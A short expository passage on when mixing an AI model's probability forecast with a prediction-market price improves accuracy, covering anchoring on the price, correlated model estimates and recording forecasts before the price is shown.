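A model that repeats the price makes the last term zero, so the mixture has the same error as the price, whatever the weight. If the model adds random changes, the mixture is less accurate than the price on average. The mixture is more accurate only if the changes tend to move towards the outcome, and a model that stays close to the price can't improve it much. Suppose the price is 60 per cent and the model's own evidence supports 80, but the model answers 62, a tenth of the way there. Averaging that with the price gives 61, which is only one of the 20 points between the price and 80.

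If estimates from ten models are all about 61 per cent, they mostly reflect the same information, so they are not ten independent confirmations of the price. Extremising their average would therefore be a mistake.

A model that is less accurate than the market price can still improve the forecast when combined with it, as a less accurate human judge can improve a group's estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that in heavily traded markets the price was more accurate than the AI system, but a mixture that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the size of models' errors correlated only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's, which also suggests that some models have something to add. An organiser can preserve that contribution by recording the model's forecast before showing it the price, as the Delphi method collects experts'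 private answers first.
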